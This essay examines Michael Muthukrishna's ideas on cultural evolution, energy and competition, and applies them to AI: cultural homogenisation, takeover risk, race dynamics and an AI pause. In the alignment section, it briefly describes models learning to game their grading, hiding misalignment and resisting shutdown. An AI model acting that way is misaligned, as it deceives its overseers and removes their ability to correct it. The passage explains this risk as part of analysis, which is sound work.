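Part of this problem is what Muthukrishna calls the illusion of explanatory depth, believing that you understand something better than you do. He also knows that people copy a successful hunter's beard along with his weapons. Schools could likewise copy a successful school's chatbot when a good head teacher was the real cause of its results. Giving schools freedom to experiment would work much better if some of them also kept comparison classes and tested pupils without the AI. Paying teachers for the methods they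 share, as Estonia did, rewards them whether or not the methods are any good.

### The paradox of diversity

If many schools take their lessons from a few AI models, pupils in different countries might also come to think more alike. Muthukrishna did not say that AI would make cultures more alike on Mindscape or Clearer Thinking, in the Futurum interview or in the published remarks from the UNDP panel. He came closest when he told Futurum that biased recommendations can "shape beliefs and values". Another speaker at the panel, the technology reporter Katie Silver, worried about countries importing AI models trained in the West that don't match their cultures. She said that such models become impossible to remove once they are built into national systems.

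Muthukrishna has a theory of why cultural difference matters, which he calls the paradox of diversity and explained to Greenberg in a discussion of immigration. People from different backgrounds bring different ideas, and new combinations of those ideas produce inventions and dishes like Hawaiian pizza. But difference also makes it harder to work together. He said the podcast would have been difficult if he and Greenberg had no common language.

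Differences in social norms are a less obvious barrier than language. Muthukrishna described a survey question in which your friend, driving too fast, hits a child, and the friend's lawyer asks you to lie about the speed. He said most Germans and Scandinavians refuse, while most Latin Americans say that of course they would lie for a friend. A court system that relies on honest witnesses will work differently in these places.

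He would assimilate people only where difference gets in the way of communication and coordination. He thinks France asks for too much sameness by recognising no hyphenated identities, and that Canada's mosaic of separate communities may split when resources run short. He prefers what he calls an umbrella model, in which a country chooses immigrants partly for the skills it lacks, helps them settle, and makes sure there are enough houses and school places for everyone.

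He did not apply the paradox to AI in that conversation, but it has mixed implications for AI. Machine translation looks like a clear gain, because two people can work together and each keep their own language. An AI that gives everyone the same plan for a lesson or a business is more troubling, because a collective brain has fewer new combinations to try when everybody starts from the same idea. It could also weaken the Estonian method, because a thousand schools free to experiment will produce less variety if they all ask the same model what to try.

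### Measuring the distance

In *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (2020), Muthukrishna, Adrian Bell, Joseph Henrich and others set out a way to quantify such differences as cultural distance. They borrowed the method from genetics, where researchers ask how much of the variation in a gene lies between two populations and how much lies within them. In place of genes, they used answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family, trust and politics.

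For example, suppose a yes-or-no question gets a yes from 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of the same size. Two people picked at random from the same country have a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48, chance of disagreeing. In the combined population, where half say yes, the chance is 0.50. The distance is the proportion by which disagreement is lower within countries than in the combined population, which is 1 − 0.48/0.50, or 0.04. If the split were 90% and 10%, the chance of disagreement within each country would fall to 0.18 and the distance would rise to 0.64. The full measure combines many questions and runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations that share no answers.

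Mohammad Atari, Henrich and colleagues applied the measure to language models in *Which Humans?* (2023). They repeatedly asked a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation between countries in that resemblance. Muthukrishna complained to Greenberg that psychologists once studied their own undergraduates and called the results human nature. Companies that say a model performs "like a human" risk the same mistake.

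Atari and colleagues tested a GPT model that is now several generations old, and they measured its default answers. A model with a Western default may still answer differently when someone writes to it in Thai or asks for a Thai point of view. Their result also doesn't show whether the model changes the people who use it.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts on cultural subjects, with or without an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also made the Indians' writing style more American and changed the content of what they wrote.

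This is direct evidence that AI can make people's work more alike, at least while they are using it. It doesn't show that the Indian participants' values changed. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in which a chatbot's covert arguments had little effect, is a reason for caution about Muthukrishna's warning. But those users were adults who already had views on a political question. A child who learns history from the same AI for ten years may have no earlier views, and no experiment has run long enough to measure the effect on such a child.

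Countries could protect themselves by building their own models, and UNDP suggests that South Asian countries could jointly make some in local languages. But if each country's model nudged its users towards the national majority view, the two countries in the example might move from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%. Muthukrishna's measure of the distance between them would rise from 0.04 to 0.64, which, taken alone, would suggest that cultural diversity had increased. Yet people within each country would disagree with one another much less than before, and most of the people anyone works with live in the same country.

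## Catastrophic risk, alignment and cooperation

Dependence on AI and cultural sameness result from how people use the technology. Another argument is that advanced AI could escape human control. Companies train models by rewarding work that scores well, and a model may learn to score well without learning to pursue the aims its makers intended. Alignment is researchers' term for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. People can notice when a weak model is misaligned and retrain it, but a model that plans better than they do might hide the failure and resist being switched off, because it can't achieve any aim once it is off.

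Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that models are already learning to game the grading.

Muthukrishna did not discuss alignment or AI takeover with Carroll on Mindscape, with Greenberg on Clearer Thinking, or in a 2024 public conversation in Sydney, published as *Michael Muthukrishna: A Theory of Everyone* (UNSW Centre for Ideas, 2024).

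This is weak evidence that he disbelieves the argument. Carroll and Greenberg had invited him to talk about a book on culture and energy, and neither asked him about AI risk. Greenberg had already discussed AI risk with Connor Leahy eight months earlier, in the episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). On another podcast, Many Minds (2024), AI was one of about ten subjects that Muthukrishna and his host touched on. His New York lab has since advertised a research post that covers AI safety, so he presumably thinks the field is worth studying.

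### Serfdom

Muthukrishna said more about AI at the Sydney event, where his host, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, asked him about it directly. He said he was "pretty bullish on AI". He calls it a fourth line of information, after genes, culture and individual experience, because it can search everything people have written and find new combinations of ideas. He also expects it to help people make decisions. Most studies report what works for a hypothetical average person, whereas an AI could find out what works for people like you.

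Brooks objected that ChatGPT steered him towards writing like an American middle manager, and asked how such tools would affect the flow of ideas between cultures. Muthukrishna agreed that people who all learn from a similar AI "might be squashing the cultural diversity", though he thought agents tuned to each user could avoid this. He mentioned safety training only as a way to make models less racist and sexist.

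Muthukrishna made his gloomiest remark about AI when an audience member asked whether it matters that the benefits are going to a small group of wealthy people. He called this "a massive problem". He said that if a few people own AI and it drives other companies out of business until everyone relies on it, the result will be a kind of serfdom and "it's game over".

In that scenario the AI does exactly what its owners want, so solving alignment would not prevent it. Greenberg discussed the same problem in a 2026 episode of Clearer Thinking, which covered whom to trust with a very powerful AI even if alignment were solved. For people who don't own the AI, serfdom under its owners might feel much like a takeover by the AI itself, but the remedies differ. Muthukrishna's main proposal in Sydney was again the land value tax, this time at a suggested rate of 6%. It would barely affect an AI company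 and would have no effect on a system that had stopped obeying its owners.

### A slow collapse

Muthukrishna has far more to say about a catastrophe caused by scarce energy. In the passage he read from his book for Quillette, he writes that "collapse is a gradual decline". In his account, energy bills rise first, followed by the prices of food and transport. People who had been free to pursue their talents go back to worrying about food and housing, and free speech and pluralism start to look like luxuries from a richer age.

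His example is Syria, where drought ruined farmland, farmers moved to cities that could not provide enough for them, and protests turned into civil war. Refugees then reached Europe, where right-wing populists gained support. According to a figure he cites, 45% of Britons said in 2015 that the crisis made them more likely to vote to leave the European Union. He says only that the refugees may have tipped the result, not that they caused Brexit.

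The decline could also become permanent. Reaching a new source of energy takes energy, so a civilisation that burns its best fuel before it has built the next source may never get another chance. Muthukrishna imagines "a failed species" stuck on a damaged planet. He does consider permanent disasters, but expects them to come from something other than AI.

Muthukrishna's usual remedy is for cities, states and schools to try different things and copy whatever works. This suits a slow collapse much better than a takeover. He told Brooks that people are terrible at designing institutions, and that Magna Carta followed many failed attempts to restrain kings. But after each charter failed, people were still around to write another. If Christiano is right, the first serious failure with a very capable AI could also be the last, and nobody would be able to learn from it. A theory built on trial and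 error needs to account for failures that prevent further attempts, and Muthukrishna did not do this in these conversations.

### The LSE panel and the Wilson conversation

On 20 June 2026 he took part in the LSE panel *Will AI secure humanity's future?*, held during a festival about existential threats, including the climate crisis, conflict and AI. The other speakers were Stephanie Hare, a broadcaster and the author of *Technology Is Not Neutral*; Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy; and Judy Wajcman, a sociologist of technology.

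LSE set out the two sides in advance. Supporters credit AI with faster research, better diagnosis and better climate models. Critics point to its energy use, biases, deepfakes and job losses, and fear that it may develop too fast for people to govern and control. LSE later published a 58-minute recording, but no transcript or summary. It has not said in writing which side Muthukrishna took, or how Hare, Shah and Wajcman replied.

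The critics' last point is a milder version of the takeover argument, because institutions can lose control of a technology even if it has no aims of its own. Muthukrishna's doubts about institutions are relevant to this version. He told Brooks that institutions from the age of whale oil and horse-drawn carriages are failing, and that it isn't clear democracy can work for millions of strangers who want different things.

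In *A Wild chat with Michael Muthukrishna*, the podcast host Sarah Wilson asked whether people can cooperate their way out of several crises at once while energy runs short. She warned listeners that she and Muthukrishna disagreed on a few points, but did not list them in her published notes. She also referred to an earlier episode about "Moloch", a popular name for competition that drives everyone into behaviour that leaves them all worse off.

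Wilson summarizes Muthukrishna's theory as saying that humans survived crises because cooperative norms kept inequality in check when energy was abundant. But Muthukrishna had earlier told Carroll that egalitarian hunter-gatherers were probably adapting to scarcity, and had agreed that inequality can drive innovation. He may have changed his mind, or Wilson may have put more weight on equality than he does. Either way, the difference matters for AI, because people who can restrain one another only in good times would find it hard to hold back during a race.

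### Why restraint fails

Carroll suggested on Mindscape that a society with a steady flow of energy might settle into a happy equilibrium. Muthukrishna answered that countries, companies and neighbours all try to outdo one another, so anyone who decides they have enough will be outcompeted by somebody who wants "a little more". He called such restraint "invadable", a term from evolutionary game theory. A behaviour is invadable if a newcomer who acts differently does better than the people already there, because others will then copy the newcomer.

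Suppose, for illustration, that two countries get 3 points each if both limit their growth. If only one does, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. If neither does, they get 1 each. Both are better off limiting growth together than racing, but if one limits its growth, the other can get 4 points instead of 3 by not limiting its own.

Muthukrishna told Carroll that evolutionary game theory has no equilibria. That is wrong as stated, and a few minutes later he described a hunter-gatherer model with two. In one, people kill each other in cycles of destructive competition until nobody is left. In the other, they share everything equally, which keeps the peace but leaves little reason to produce more. Herders and farmers who don't share this way eventually displace the groups that do. So restraint can hold within a group that enforces it, but in his account it fails when outsiders arrive who never accepted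 the rules.

He repeated the argument in Sydney when Brooks asked about degrowth, the idea that rich countries should deliberately shrink their economies. Muthukrishna called it "a pathway to poverty" and said that anyone who slows down "unilaterally" will lose to someone who keeps growing. Yet he also thinks Europe lives partly off American inventions. Europe may be poorer for innovating less, but nobody has displaced the Europeans, which suggests that the consequences of losing can be quite mild.

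### What this would mean for an AI pause

Muthukrishna made this argument about economic growth. He did not apply it to AI, either in Sydney or on Mindscape. If it also holds for AI, a company that pauses to make its models safer will fall behind companies that don't.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

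Muthukrishna's argument would suggest a number about that small, since one company can't hold back an industry. But Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment, and six weeks could be useful for both even if the rest of the world didn't slow down at all. The delay is also too short to show whether a careful company gets outcompeted.

Others accept his description of competition but draw the opposite conclusion. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger says that competitive pressure keeps people working to produce more stuff when they might be happier with their families. He thinks AI leads further in that direction, towards things that are in nobody's particular interest. In the episode *Darwinian Demons*, Kristian Rönn discussed the AI race in similar terms with Greenberg (2025), and they also discussed how countries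 might cooperate despite their national interests.

An obvious objection to Muthukrishna is that agreements and enforcement can change the incentives. In the example above, a country gains 1 point if it stops cooperating. Suppose the two countries sign a treaty with inspectors who catch half of all violations. If the penalty is worth more than 2 points, a country that cheats will lose on average. Muthukrishna allows for this. He told Carroll that a theory of society is broken if it needs a complete change in human nature, but he made an exception for "constraining in some way". Courts and police are constraints of this kind, and his theory of cooperation depends on them.

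The danger can also change the incentives. Suppose that a country racing alone has some chance of causing a disaster that leaves it with 0 points. If that chance exceeds a quarter, racing alone for 4 points is worth less on average than the 3 from mutual restraint. A government that believed Christiano might hold back without a treaty, as long as it was sure that its rivals would too. A government that put the risk at 5% would still race, even if it cared just as much about survival.

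If the rival is already racing, though, a country gains nothing by holding back, so it races too, however high the risk. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but anyone who expects the others to wander off does better to chase a hare. The notes for Many Minds link to a preprint by Muthukrishna and his colleagues called *The size of the stag determines the level of cooperation*. In his theory, people cooperate on the largest scale that still benefits each of them. Avoiding an AI takeover would benefit everyone, so by his reasoning a worldwide agreement is possible, provided each side can check on the others.

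Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, worries about a "race to the bottom" among the top AI companies and has called for "smart regulation", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Rules in one country would not bind the outsiders Muthukrishna describes, the companies and governments that never agreed to them. An agreement would have to include everyone who can train the most advanced models.

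### Stagnation and electricity

In the passage he read for Quillette, Muthukrishna writes of "a great stagnation in productivity". He thinks people are running out of ways to do more with the same energy, just as the energy ceiling is coming down. In Sydney he used lighting as an example. Old bulbs turned 2 or 3% of their electricity into light, he said, and LEDs are close to 100%, so there is almost nothing left to gain. His figure for LEDs is too high, since they still lose a good deal of power as heat, but no bulb can exceed 100%.

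AI has since improved on one of the most widely used calculations in computing, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n data points. Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that OpenAI had produced a machine-checked proof in November 2026 that about n times the square root of log n steps are enough in the standard linear-circuit model. Ignoring constant factors, this cuts the steps for a million data points from roughly 20 million to about 4.5 million, but those factors could cancel the gain in practice.

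People had used the older method for sixty years without finding that saving, so in this case at least, there were still efficiencies left to find. But by Maier's account, the same proof shows that no method in that model can do fundamentally better, so the Fourier transform has a lower limit like the one Muthukrishna describes for light bulbs. A limit on one calculation is little evidence about the countless others.

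A result like this is hard to reconcile with a stagnation in discovery. But Muthukrishna's claim was about productivity, and a proof doesn't raise productivity until somebody builds it into a product that saves time or power. He had already changed his view somewhat by 2024, when he told Brooks that AI's ability to recombine ideas opened up "massive" possibilities.

AI's demand for electricity fits his theory better. He told Carroll that it doesn't matter how fancy your technology is if you can't charge it. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A collective brain that includes machines needs a great deal of energy, and a country that can't supply it will have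 to rent its AI from abroad.

High demand doesn't show that the ceiling is falling, though. Muthukrishna's evidence for that is the falling return on the search for oil, and we can't learn anything about that return from a new data centre. A shortage of chips could also hold AI back. In his book, he warns that Taiwan makes nine out of ten of the chips in the world's phones, laptops and web servers, and that nobody is ready for a shock to the supply.

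AI's heavy use of power could even make an agreement on AI easier to enforce, since inspectors could easily find a building that draws as much electricity as a city. AI might also help raise the energy ceiling. Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, which Muthukrishna attributes to coal, oil and gas. If Muthukrishna is right about energy, AI could have that much impact only by unlocking a new energy source. He hopes most for nuclear fusion, which he told Brooks was "between next Monday and 30 years" away.
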